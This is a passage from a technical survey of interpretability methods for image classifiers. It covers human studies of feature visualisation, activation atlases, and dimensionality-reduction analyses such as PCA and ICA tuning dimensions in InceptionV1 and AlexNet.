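The synthetic images helped, since the ten experts scored close to 50% without any reference images. But dataset examples helped more in every version. In the first experiment, participants were also more confident with dataset examples, and 3.7 seconds faster on average when they answered correctly. Experts did no better than laypeople, and channels hand-picked as easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones.

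The dataset examples arguably had an unfair advantage, because they came from the same dataset as the two photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural images. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which kind of reference image would be better for predicting the response to drawings or other unfamiliar inputs.

The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the dataset examples did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimiser at the dataset examples' activation level, the images had little contrast and hardly showed any meaningful features. With this method, people can therefore recognise features only at activations far above those that photographs produce.

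Three participants said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can do using only these images. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which give almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should then have dropped to 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. If the weak images all show corn, for example, a person can reject the photograph of corn without knowing what the unit detects.

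Some of the 82% for synthetic images may therefore come from elimination, and 50% is too low a baseline. But elimination doesn't fully explain the advantage of dataset examples, because they also worked better when participants saw one strong image and no weak ones.

### Several images and diverse images

Showing nine strong and nine weak images instead of a single strong one raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for dataset examples but by only 7 for synthetic images.

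It is unclear whether diversity helped, because nobody compared nine diverse images with nine made without the diversity term. Borowski and colleagues used the term whenever they made more than one synthetic image, so the number of images and their diversity changed together. Zimmermann and colleagues also used diverse images throughout their later experiments.

Some results suggest that diverse reference images can confuse people. For one unit, only four of the ten experts were right with synthetic images, but nine were right with dataset examples. For another unit, the reverse was true. In both cases, Borowski and colleagues had the impression that the reference images were hard to use because they were so varied. This may be a problem for any method that shows facets side by side. If three images show cats, three show foxes and three show cars, a person looking for what all nine share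 will find nothing useful. It might help to sort the images by facet and tell participants that a match with any one facet is enough, but these experiments did not test this.

### Covering part of a photograph

The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate what causes an activation from what merely appears alongside it, as with the dog and the tennis ball. The task with two photographs doesn't test whether they do, because someone who wrongly believes that the unit detects tennis balls will still pick the correct photograph, which shows both the dog and the ball.

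Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people can predict how a change to an image affects a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square 40% as wide as the image. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The experiment covered 18 units of InceptionV1, with 50 online participants for each of five sets of reference images.

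Participants who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, and those who saw nine synthetic images were right 67% of the time. The other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. One saw dataset examples, another saw five dataset examples and four synthetic images, and the third saw dataset examples with everything blurred except the patch that activated the unit most. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the rest. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the online participants.

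People did slightly better with the synthetic images than with no images, but they beat two rules that require no knowledge of the unit by only about four points. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered is right 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area.

The similar scores are weak evidence that all the reference images are equally informative, because the task may be too hard to reveal differences between them. A large square can cover both the dog and the ball, and in some trials the two activations differed little. Accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. Even with the blurred images, which make the important patch almost obvious, people did no better than with the others.

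Fel and colleagues' MACO images did help people in a task of this kind, as the previous section described. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which reports the same experiment, all the units came from the output layer. This makes the task easier, because anyone who recognises a milk can in the visualisation can look for the copy in which the milk can is still visible, whereas a hidden unit may respond to something that has no name.

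### Larger networks and weaker activations

Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more units, so fewer features should have to share one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the two-photograph task. They recruited more than 1,900 crowd workers to test 767 units in nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million.

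None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Participants were about 80% accurate with dataset examples for all nine networks. They were also more accurate with dataset examples than with synthetic images in every network where they saw both. The researchers left out synthetic images for vision transformers because they found no method they trusted. Training ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples made its synthetic images significantly more useful, but still much less useful than dataset examples.

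The control experiment by Colin and colleagues casts doubt on the small differences between these networks. ResNet-50 scored 83% and a vision transformer 80%, but the transformer was about 27 points above the score people can reach by elimination alone, while ResNet-50 was about 23 points above its equivalent baseline. This correction is available for only two of the nine networks. It is similar in size to the differences between networks, so the ranking is unreliable, but a dramatic improvement from scale would probably still have been visible.

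Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also made the task harder for two of the networks. In the main experiment, the two photographs came from the extreme ends of a unit's activation range. In the harder version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than almost all other images did. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic images and dropped sharply with dataset examples, so the visualisations had helped people recognise only the very strongest images.

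Facets could explain this drop if the reference images show one facet and photographs at the 99th percentile show another. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered something like this and rejected it, because a unit's activations formed a single smooth peak instead of separate ones. That isn't conclusive, because two facets whose activations overlap can also produce a single peak. In CLIP's Africa unit, medium activations seem to mean something different from strong ones. But even if facets explain the drop, the person looking at the visualisation still can't predict what the unit will do.

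People also don't seem to notice when synthetic images mislead them. Confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for almost all the networks when people saw dataset examples, but for two networks at most when they saw synthetic images. High readability ratings, like those for the images from *VITAL*, therefore can't replace testing whether people can predict what a network does.

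Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating options. Participants see a MACO image, nine dataset examples, and heat maps of where the feature is active in each example. They then either click where they expect the feature in a new photograph or describe the feature in words. The features are directions in activation space, rather than single neurons, and were found by a sparse autoencoder, a trained model that expresses a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

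The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance, participants' clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four widely used models of about the same size trained without such labels. Participants were most confident about the features of one of these four, DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks. Everyone saw synthetic images and photographs together, so the experiment does not repeat the earlier comparison, but it suggests that people can locate many features well when they have heat maps and photographs as well as a synthetic image.

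### Following the activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined activations inside the network instead of asking people. They argue that if a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network processes photographs of cats, it should activate largely the same intermediate units as those photographs do. They tested this on InceptionV1's class outputs because the training labels determine what each output should detect.

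For each layer, they compared the activations that two images produce, using Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the activations from lowest to highest for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. They then rescaled the result:

similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of the same class, r_same is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.35, 0.5 and 0.3, the similarity would be 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. For a visualisation of cats, a value of 1 means it resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

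The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. This is unsurprising, since the optimiser had raised an output at the end of the network.

The low values in the earliest layers aren't a serious problem, because a picture can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. The middle layers matter more, since units there respond to complex patterns and parts of objects. Differences between facets don't explain the result, because photographs of one class also show different facets, and the scale accounts for this by counting their similarity to each other as 1.

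Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This goes somewhat further than their evidence, which comes from one visualisation method and one network. The correlation also weights every unit in a layer equally. If only a few dozen units mattered for "cat", the visualisation could activate exactly those units and still score badly because of the others. Repeating the comparison with units weighted by their contribution to the output would show whether this happens.

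Geirhos and colleagues treat the comparison as a minimum requirement, so a method that passes it may still be misleading. VITAL, for instance, should do well on this test partly because it is designed to match the activations of real photographs.

### What the strongest image leaves open

Researchers can also build a network whose visualisations do not reflect its behaviour on natural images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore proved several theorems about when a visualisation is guaranteed to be informative.

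The analysis assumes that a unit's activation f(x) lies between 0 and 1, and that the visualisation is perfect. The user gets the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, and may then use any rule to predict f(x) for other images.

Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation requires no visualisation and is never wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem shows that, for neural networks in general, no rule based on the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit, there is another with the same two extreme images for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. Knowing that the network was trained in the usual way, or that its output always rises when its inputs rise, does not help. A second theorem shows that no rule is even guaranteed to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum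 or the minimum.

Two made-up pepper units illustrate the problem. Let "red" and "green" measure, from 0 to 1, how much of each kind of pepper is in the image. The first unit computes 0.9 × red + 0.1 × green, and the second computes 0.1 × red + 0.9 × green. Both reach their maximum when red and green are both 1, and their minimum when both are 0, so their visualisations are identical. But for a red pepper alone, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. A prediction based only on the visualisation must be the same for both units, so it is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

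These units are weighted sums, which come with no guarantee once they have more than one input. Guarantees exist for weighted sums of a single input and for units whose activation never changes. If the user knows that a unit's activation changes only slowly from one image to another, they can also tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The theorems are about the worst case, where a guarantee has to cover every possible image, including static. People mostly want to know how a network responds to photographs, and in the experiments they predicted those responses better than chance. The theorems also assume that the user sees only the two extreme images. In the pepper example, adding an image of a red pepper alone, with its activation, would be enough to tell the units apart. This supports showing several facets together with their activations, although each extra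 image gives the function's value at only one point.

### The rest of a unit's range

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a real unit's effect occurs on images other than those that activate it most. They set one unit of ResNet-50 at a time to zero and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of error, on each of 50,000 photographs. They then added up the sizes of these changes and calculated what share of the total came from the images that activated the unit most. The table shows this share averaged over all units.

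| Images with the highest activations | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 31% |
| 25,000 | 77% |

Each of the top images matters more than an average one. The top 100 make up 0.2% of the photographs but account for 1.5% of the effect. They are so few, though, that most of the effect comes from other images. Even the top 1,000 images, the number that multifaceted feature visualisation uses for a hidden unit, would account for only a tenth of the effect in this network.

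These shares alone don't show that the top images are misleading. If a unit responds to the same thing at every level, its strongest images explain the weaker ones too. Oikarinen and Weng give an example of each case. One unit responds to birds throughout its range, though to different kinds at different levels. Another responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. (Sled dogs might connect the two, but the activations alone can't confirm that.)

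Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …, where each weight multiplies the probability that the concept is in the image. The description predicts an activation for any new photograph, and the correlation between predicted and real activations measures its quality. Crowd workers tested single-concept descriptions of 100 random units in each of two networks by judging whether the concepts were present in photographs. Even the best method's concepts had an average correlation with the activations of only 0.10 to 0.25, depending on the network and on how the ratings were combined.

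La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, had already suggested describing each part of the range separately. Earlier methods of this type considered only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations and looked for the concept whose location in the images matched them best. La Rosa and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Collect all of a unit's non-zero activations and divide them into clusters, so that each cluster covers one range, from weak to strong.
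2. For each range, mark the areas of each image where the unit's activation falls within it.
3. Search for a logical formula, made of labelled concepts joined by "or", "and" or "and not", whose areas best match the marked ones.

The match is the area that the unit and the concept share, divided by the total area they cover. If the unit covers 50 pixels, the concept covers 60, and they share 30, the match is 30 / 80 = 0.375. In preliminary experiments, changing the range changed which categories of concept the search returned, and the network used several ranges in its decisions.

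A formula such as "cat or car" resembles a list of facets, but also shows how strongly the unit responds to them. The search can find only concepts that someone has labelled in the dataset. Longer formulas also raise the score almost automatically, so a long list of alternatives is not good evidence that the unit has many facets.

### Visualisations as hypotheses

In 2017, Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Borowski and colleagues compare Olah and colleagues' approach to natural science, in which researchers study a network and make claims about it that further observations can refute. On this view, researchers use a visualisation to form a hypothesis, for example that a unit detects fur, and then test it on real data. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network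 but not for confirming claims about it, and always together with dataset examples and other methods.

This is a good response to the theorems, because a hypothesis needs no guarantee if someone tests it afterwards. It also partly addresses the layer-by-layer comparison, since a picture that activates unusual units in earlier layers can still suggest the right idea. Participants in these experiments typically decided within seconds, whereas a researcher may spend hours on one unit and can also examine its weights.

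It is a weaker answer to the comparison with dataset examples, because a visualisation is only worth making if it suggests something the photographs would not. In the experiment with covered photographs, people who saw both kinds of image did no better than those who saw only dataset examples. Synthetic images seem to have helped in individual cases, such as the fur unit, but the experiments did not measure how often this happens or how often the pictures suggest something false.

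It also doesn't help with hypotheses that nobody thinks of. An image that maximises the snow unit gives no reason to look for dogs, and checking the snow hypothesis against the unit's top photographs would only seem to confirm it. The test has to include photographs from the whole range of activations.

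## A map of a whole layer: the activation atlas

The activation atlas covers a whole layer at once, starting from whatever activations ordinary photographs produce. The methods described so far start from a chosen unit, class or theme, and most of them consider only strong activations. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced the atlas in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* to show which combinations of units a network commonly uses. They compare units to the letters of the alphabet, from which a reader learns much less about English than from the words they form.

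### Building the atlas

The main example is mixed4c, a layer of 512 channels about halfway through InceptionV1. The method has five steps.

1. Run a million random ImageNet training images through the network, and keep the 512 activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Place the million points on a flat map with UMAP (or t-SNE).
3. Draw a grid over the map.
4. Average the activations of the points in each cell.
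5. Synthesise a small image, or icon, for each average.

The Distill article's interactive viewer offers grids from 20 by 20 to 320 by 320 cells. If the points were spread evenly, each cell would hold 2,500 of them in the coarsest grid and about ten in the finest.

To draw an icon, the optimiser looks for an image that maximises

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

where v is the cell's average and h is the list of activations that the new image produces at one position. This is the dot product of h and v multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose v is (1, 1), for equal amounts of stripes and spots. An image with only strong stripes, h = (10, 0), has the same dot product with v as an image with both, h = (5, 5), namely 10. But the cosine is 0.71 for the first image and 1 for the second. With n = 4, the value in *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook of code that reproduces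 the method, their scores are 2.5 and 10. The angle therefore keeps the optimiser from drawing only the easiest part of a combination.

Carter and colleagues also "whiten" the activations, which gives less weight to directions in which activations are large for most images. They found that this improved the icons, but they do not fully understand why.

An icon shows the direction of an average activation but not its strength. The notebook's version of UMAP also compares activations only by angle, so it treats a weak and a strong activation in the same direction as identical. If a network distinguishes two things by activation strength, as CLIP's Africa unit seems to, such an atlas could fail to show the difference.

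### Regions and paths

In the atlas of mixed4c, neighbouring icons mostly look alike. Animal heads fill the top left. The icons below them show fur and the backs of animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, followed by beaches and water. Other regions show lettering, people and fruit, with the fruit arranged mostly by colour.

Each cell also has a label, the class it supports most. To find it, Carter and colleagues compute an attribution score for each activation vector and class, then average the scores over the cell. The score is the dot product of the vector with the gradient of the class output. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but the people region supports classes for things that people use, wear or do, such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". Watery cells support "starfish" and "hippopotamus" although no animal is visible in them. In early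 layers the scores are small and the labels fairly arbitrary, because a texture alone is weak evidence of the class.

Some routes across the map show a recognisable change. The pieces of fruit change in size and number along one route. Others lead from a single person to a crowd, from water over a beach to rocky cliffs, and from plants in focus to blurred ones. Carter and colleagues suggest that the network could use blur to judge size, because close-ups of insects tend to have blurrier backgrounds than photographs of monkeys.

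They caution that they drew these paths on the finished map and do not know how the paths run through the original 512 dimensions. A path from one person to a crowd doesn't show that the network has a direction for the number of people. One could test for such a direction by checking whether the averages along the path lie roughly on a line, and whether moving in the same direction from a new starting point also adds people.

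Atlases of successive layers suggest how the network builds up concepts. The cells that support "cabbage" show nonspecific textures in the early layer mixed3b, leaves of any plant in mixed4c, and leaves curled into a ball in mixed5b, the last layer before the class outputs. For "sandbar", sand and water have separate icons in mixed4c but share one in mixed5b. The network may be combining the two concepts, but each position in a later layer also covers a larger part of the photograph, which is more likely to contain both sand and water.

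### The regions behind one class

Carter and colleagues study a single class by fading out the cells that do not support it. For "fireboat" in mixed4d, this leaves separate regions for windows, cranes and water. The window region supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the surroundings (water or buildings) help distinguish the two classes at this layer.

They also make class activation atlases, which map only the activations that support one class, usually with t-SNE. Carter (2019) describes several in a blog post with the same title as the article. The atlas for "red fox" shows pointed ears, white snouts in red fur, and snowy or wooded backgrounds. The one for "artichoke" shows the vegetable's texture at many sizes and purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossom.

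The flowers are a good candidate for a facet of "artichoke", and the evidence for them is in one respect better than in multifaceted feature visualisation. In that method, the clusters for a class output do not depend on the weights that lead to it, whereas an activation appears on this map only if it supports the class. A background that had no effect on the output would have an attribution of zero and be left off the map. The support is exact because the class outputs are weighted sums of the activations in mixed5b.

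The atlas does not distinguish facets from parts. Artichoke heads and artichoke flowers are alternatives, either of which might be enough for the label, whereas windows, a crane and water are parts of one scene. The atlas shows both cases the same way because it keeps only one position from each photograph, so it doesn't record which things appeared together. An analyst would have to go back to the photographs to find out.

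### Pasting a baseball next to a whale

Carter and colleagues also used the atlas to predict the network's mistakes. To compare two classes, they arranged icons from left to right by how much more each supports one class than the other. When they compared "great white shark" with "grey whale", one icon on the shark side looked like a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to the red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. So they pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

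Other comparisons led to similar tests. A round, shiny icon that supports "scuba diver" over "snorkel" supports "steam locomotive" most of all, apparently because the network uses its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Noodles support "wok" over "frying pan", probably because they appear more often with woks in the training photographs. The network can learn this association without any visual resemblance between the two.

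For each comparison, Carter and colleagues tried ten patches on 1,000 training images. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 40% of images, or 50% when they chose the best corner and size for each image. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, a patch of noodles in a corner worked 45% of the time, and some other patches worked up to 93%.

This is better evidence than a readable picture, because people used the map to predict an effect and then produced it by altering photographs. Carter and colleagues also tried patches of random noise, to check whether covering part of the whale was enough to change the label. Noise is a weak control, because it doesn't show how often a patch of some other object would change the label from whale to shark. They add that some comparisons reveal no such patches and that some icons have no effect, so the success rates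 apply to selected cases. Adversarial patches, which an optimiser designs to fool a network, work much more reliably, but making them doesn't require understanding the network.

### Maps of photographs and graphs of channels

An older map, Karpathy's *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, shows the photographs themselves. It arranges 50,000 ImageNet validation images by applying t-SNE to their fc7 codes. The viewer has to guess why two photographs are neighbours, whereas an atlas icon is meant to show what the activations have in common. The icon also describes a patch instead of a whole image. Because photographs helped people so much more in the experiments with two photographs, the best map would probably show both photographs and icons.

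Karpathy also made a version of the map that shows where reducing 4,096 dimensions to two has put dissimilar pictures side by side. The seams between neighbouring pictures are bright red where their full codes are far apart and black where they are close. The same seams would be easy to add to an atlas, and would show where neighbouring cells are not really similar.

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) object in *SUMMIT* that atlases depend on random samples, take a lot of computation and ignore the connections between layers. Their system, Summit, summarises each class of InceptionV1 as a graph of channels, using all 1.2 million training images. For every image, it takes each channel's highest activation and records the strongest channels until they make up 3% of the layer's total. It then counts how many of the class's images each channel was recorded for. To link the layers, it measures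 how much each channel contributes to each channel of the next layer and records the five largest contributions. A version of PageRank, the algorithm for ranking web pages, picks out the most important channels and links.

The graph for "tench", a fish, has many detectors for fingers, hands and people, and none for fish until layer mixed4d. Most of the training photographs of tench show someone holding the fish. The graph for "lionfish", a fish with venomous spines, has no detectors for people. Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses people to recognise a tench. The graph makes this likely, though covering the hands in some photographs would test it more directly.

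Summit shows how the parts of a class fit together across layers, which an atlas cannot do, but it loses facets because it counts each channel separately. Suppose half the photographs of a class activate channels A and B, and the other half activate C and D. Summit's counts would be the same if half activated A and C, and the other half B and D. An atlas would put these combinations in different places, as long as the channels in each combination are active at the same position in a photograph.

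### Averages that match no photograph

If a cell in the atlas contains activations from both red and green peppers, its average lies between them, and its icon is a blend like the one that activation maximisation produced for the made-up pepper unit. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a cell's average may not lie near any real group of activations, and that a badly chosen grid can hide important features.

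Activation Atlas reports that k-means and other clustering methods produced subjectively worse images than the grid. This supports using the grid for a readable picture, but doesn't show that its averages are more faithful. It would help to report how closely the activations in each cell match their average.

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) cluster activations in their original space instead of averaging over areas of a flat map. They divide the activations into overlapping ranges by length, cluster each range separately, and link clusters that share points. This produces a graph with branches and loops, and they found that separate branches often correspond to meaningful distinctions. For each cluster they draw icons for individual activations as well as for the average, so a viewer can check whether the average is a blend. But someone still has to choose the ranges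 and the clustering settings.

### Measuring the distortion

How often a grid cell mixes different things depends on how well the map keeps neighbours together. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured this for maps of biological cells based on gene activity. For each cell, they compared its 30 nearest neighbours on the map with those in the original data. The average dissimilarity, where 0 means the same neighbours and 1 means none in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, a cell keeps only about 14 of its 30 neighbours. The order of distances between cell types also changed greatly, with correlations of at most 0.4 between the map and the data. Within small groups of cells, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew 4- to 200-fold.

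Chari and Pachter conclude that such maps do more harm than good in exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) disagree in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They confirm that the maps distort distances and recover fewer than 40% of a point's ten nearest neighbours, but find that a cell's neighbours on the map are still usually of the same type. Predicting a cell's type from its neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map was over 90% accurate, compared with under 62% for the first two principal components. PCA can keep more components, but then the result can't be plotted in two dimensions. Many of the type labels came from clustering, but the conclusion also held for simulated data with known types.

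The second result matters more for an atlas, because averaging points of the same kind is usually harmless even if they are not exact neighbours. Distances between regions still mean little, so fruit lying nearer to people than to fur on the map would not be evidence that the network represents fruit as more like people.

The gaps between regions are unreliable too. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, simulated two overlapping groups of points and moved an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its place on the t-SNE map jumped from one group to the other. Carter and colleagues describe a vague "mammalian" area in mixed4a developing into well-defined "peninsulas" in later layers. The icons become more specific, but the gaps between the peninsulas may come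 partly from the projection method.

Liu and colleagues found the same problem in a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they added pictures of textures, which belong to none of the classes, t-SNE placed some of them inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and cars. In the original space, these textures resembled both the other textures and the photographs. An atlas would average the textures in the deer cluster with the deer, without any sign that they were different.

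One proposed warning score measures how far a point moves on the map when its activations change moderately. For three clusters, the score ranked a misplaced texture above an ordinary image about 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes it useful for finding suspicious cells, but a low score is not enough to show that a cell is reliable.

The layout also depends on the sample and the settings. McInnes and colleagues compared maps of part of a dataset with maps of the whole and found UMAP much more stable than t-SNE, though neither can reproduce its layout exactly. Bergam and colleagues found that one badly placed point could destroy the clusters on a t-SNE map of 1,000 points. A single point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shape of its clusters considerably. Liu and colleagues add that setting t-SNE's perplexity low creates small clusters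 that do not exist in the data.

Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations are often enough for an atlas, but a sample that large can still miss rare facets. Even a million images include only about 1,000 from each class. A facet that appears in 1% of a class's images would contribute about ten activations. Some of those would come from the background, and the rest would barely affect the average in a large cell.

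### An atlas for one unit

The whole-layer atlas is less helpful for studying a single hidden unit. One could colour each cell by the unit's average activation, but the icons would still show the combined activity of all 512 channels. A unit that responds only to windows, for example, might fire strongly in a cell whose icon shows windows above water.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, solve much of this problem by mapping attributions instead of activations. For each image, they multiply every activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the chosen unit, as in Goh and colleagues' faceted method. Windows above water and windows above a street then appear in the same place on the map if the unit responds only to windows. Red and green peppers appear in different places if they activate the unit through different channels,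 even when its output is the same for both.

From 100,000 images, Hamblin and colleagues keep the 10,000 with the largest attributions, lay them out with UMAP and draw an icon for the average of each cell. They run every icon back through the network and colour its border by the unit's activation. The border colours are a useful check on the averages, because they show whether a blend still activates the unit as expected.

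The selection includes images that suppress the unit as well as images that excite it. On the map for unit 9 of mixed3b, these images meet in a region where the unit fires only moderately because smooth, broad patterns suppress it. The strongest dataset examples would not show this. Hamblin and colleagues warn that superposition can produce the same mix of excitation and suppression. If unrelated features share channels with the unit's own, they may add excitation that other weights then cancel. An image can therefore have large attributions and appear on the map even though it contains nothing the unit detects.

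## Principal components against neurons: the AlexNet study

Carter and colleagues picked the routes across their atlas by eye, so they could not tell whether the route from one person to a crowd followed a fixed direction in activation space. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) instead found a set of directions first, by fitting PCA or a similar method to a layer's activations, then synthesised pictures along each direction to see what changed.

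Dey and colleagues took the idea of a tuning dimension from neuroscience. A tuning dimension is an attribute of what an animal sees, such as the angle of an edge, that accounts for much of the variation in how a group of neurons responds. Living neurons are hard to record from, so finding a group's tuning dimensions usually takes decades of trial and error. Dey and colleagues hoped to automate the search in artificial networks, whose activations are easy to record. In a second stage, they compared principal components with single neurons as a way of explaining AlexNet.

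### Pictures along a component

The 2020 method collects a million lists of activations from InceptionV1 in the same way as the atlas. It then has four steps.

1. Fit a method, such as PCA, that describes each list of activations by a few scores.
2. For each score, choose 32 evenly spaced values between the lowest and the highest in the data.
3. Convert each value back into a full list of activations.
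4. Synthesise an image whose activations, at every position, point in the same direction as that list. The optimiser does this by maximising the average cosine of the angle between them.

This gives a series of 32 pictures for each component. With PCA, the two ends should show opposite things, and the middle corresponds to the average activation. Dey and colleagues also tried spacing the values so that equal numbers of data points lay between them. Because most activations are at or near zero, too many of the pictures then came from that region.

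The AlexNet study compared PCA with three alternatives. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) searches for recurring patterns, as in Wei and colleagues' work on styles. Locally linear embedding (LLE) describes each point as a weighted sum of its neighbours, then searches for a simpler arrangement that keeps the same weights. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions whose scores are statistically independent.

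ICA can separate things that PCA cannot. According to *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026), PCA misses some of the structure in data because it uses only the covariance matrix. Suppose that stripes and spots each appear in one photograph in ten, independently, and that stripes raise one unit by a fixed amount and spots raise another by the same amount. The variance is then the same in every direction, so PCA cannot distinguish these two units from two diagonal directions that each mix stripes with spots. But the 90% of photographs without stripes all have the same score for stripes, whereas only the 81% with neither pattern share a score on the diagonal that adds the two. ICA picks the directions whose scores look least like a bell curve, which here are the directions for stripes and spots.

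### A filter bank with known answers

Dey and colleagues tested the four methods on an artificial layer whose tuning dimensions they already knew. They built it from Gabor filters, small patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges. Similar filters appear in the human visual system and in the early layers of trained networks. The layer had 28 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, to match the Gabor filters in InceptionV1's first layer. The filters differed only in frequency (how close together the stripes are), angle and phase (where the light and dark bands fall).

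Each method got the same result with three components as with six:

| Attribute | PCA | ICA | NMF | LLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | found | found | missed | missed |
| Angle | missed | found | missed | missed |
| Phase | found | found | missed | missed |

Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed the angle because its components must be at right angles to each other, a constraint that ICA does not have. This is plausible, but PCA probably kept the information, spread over several components. According to *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), FastICA, the standard version of ICA, starts by applying PCA, so its first three components cover the same three-dimensional space as the first three principal components. If ICA could find the angle in that space, the principal components must contain it too. Someone who looks at one principal component at a time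 could therefore miss an attribute that the components together describe well.

The result for NMF is less informative. The pictures along each NMF pattern showed no meaningful variation, and Dey and colleagues suggest that this could be because NMF scores cannot be negative. But their way of drawing the pictures may be enough to explain it, because step 4 matches the direction of a list of activations but not its length. Suppose an NMF pattern is (1, 2) and the scores for the other patterns are zero. Points along it, such as (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), all have the same direction, so the optimiser gets the same target every time. The method would therefore draw nearly identical pictures along any NMF pattern, however meaningful the pattern was. Points along a principal component, by contrast, are shifted by the average. If the average is (2, 2) and the component runs along (1, −1), the points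 include (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), which have different directions.

Even for ICA, finding an attribute means only that a person could see it change along the series. A component is a straight line, so the point halfway between the activations for vertical and horizontal stripes is a blend of the two, which might look more like a grid than like diagonal stripes.

### The first two layers of InceptionV1

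A trained network doesn't come with a list of the features it has learned, so Dey and colleagues used a substitute: a catalogue in which Olah and colleagues had sorted the neurons of InceptionV1's early layers into families by hand. From the families of Gabor filters and colour detectors, they expected to find seven tuning dimensions: frequency, angle, phase and four colour contrasts (green/purple, orange/blue, green/red and blue/red).

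With 16 components, ICA found all seven in each of the first two layers. PCA missed the contrast between green and red in both layers, and missed frequency in the first.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the people who expected the seven attributes also judged whether the pictures showed them. Each layer has 16 series to look through, which gives a hopeful viewer many chances to find a match. Dey and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, and published the pictures behind each judgement so that readers can check them. The catalogue also describes single neurons, so the match shows that the components can recover what studying neurons had already revealed, but not whether they reveal anything more.

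The approach was hard to extend to higher layers. Interpreting one series took about two minutes, the next layers had at least 192 neurons each, and nobody had a clear list of what to expect there.

### Real patches instead of synthetic images

In *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*, a master's-length project at the University of Waterloo, Dey (2021) reported a simpler way to make the series that was good enough to study every layer of AlexNet. In a later journal article, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argued that principal components explain AlexNet better than neurons do.

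The new method searches a collection of real photographs rather than using an optimiser. For each point along a component, it finds the patches whose activations lie closest to that point. Each patch is the size of the image area that feeds into one neuron in that layer. Dey and colleagues make a series for a neuron in the same way, by moving the target point along that neuron's axis.

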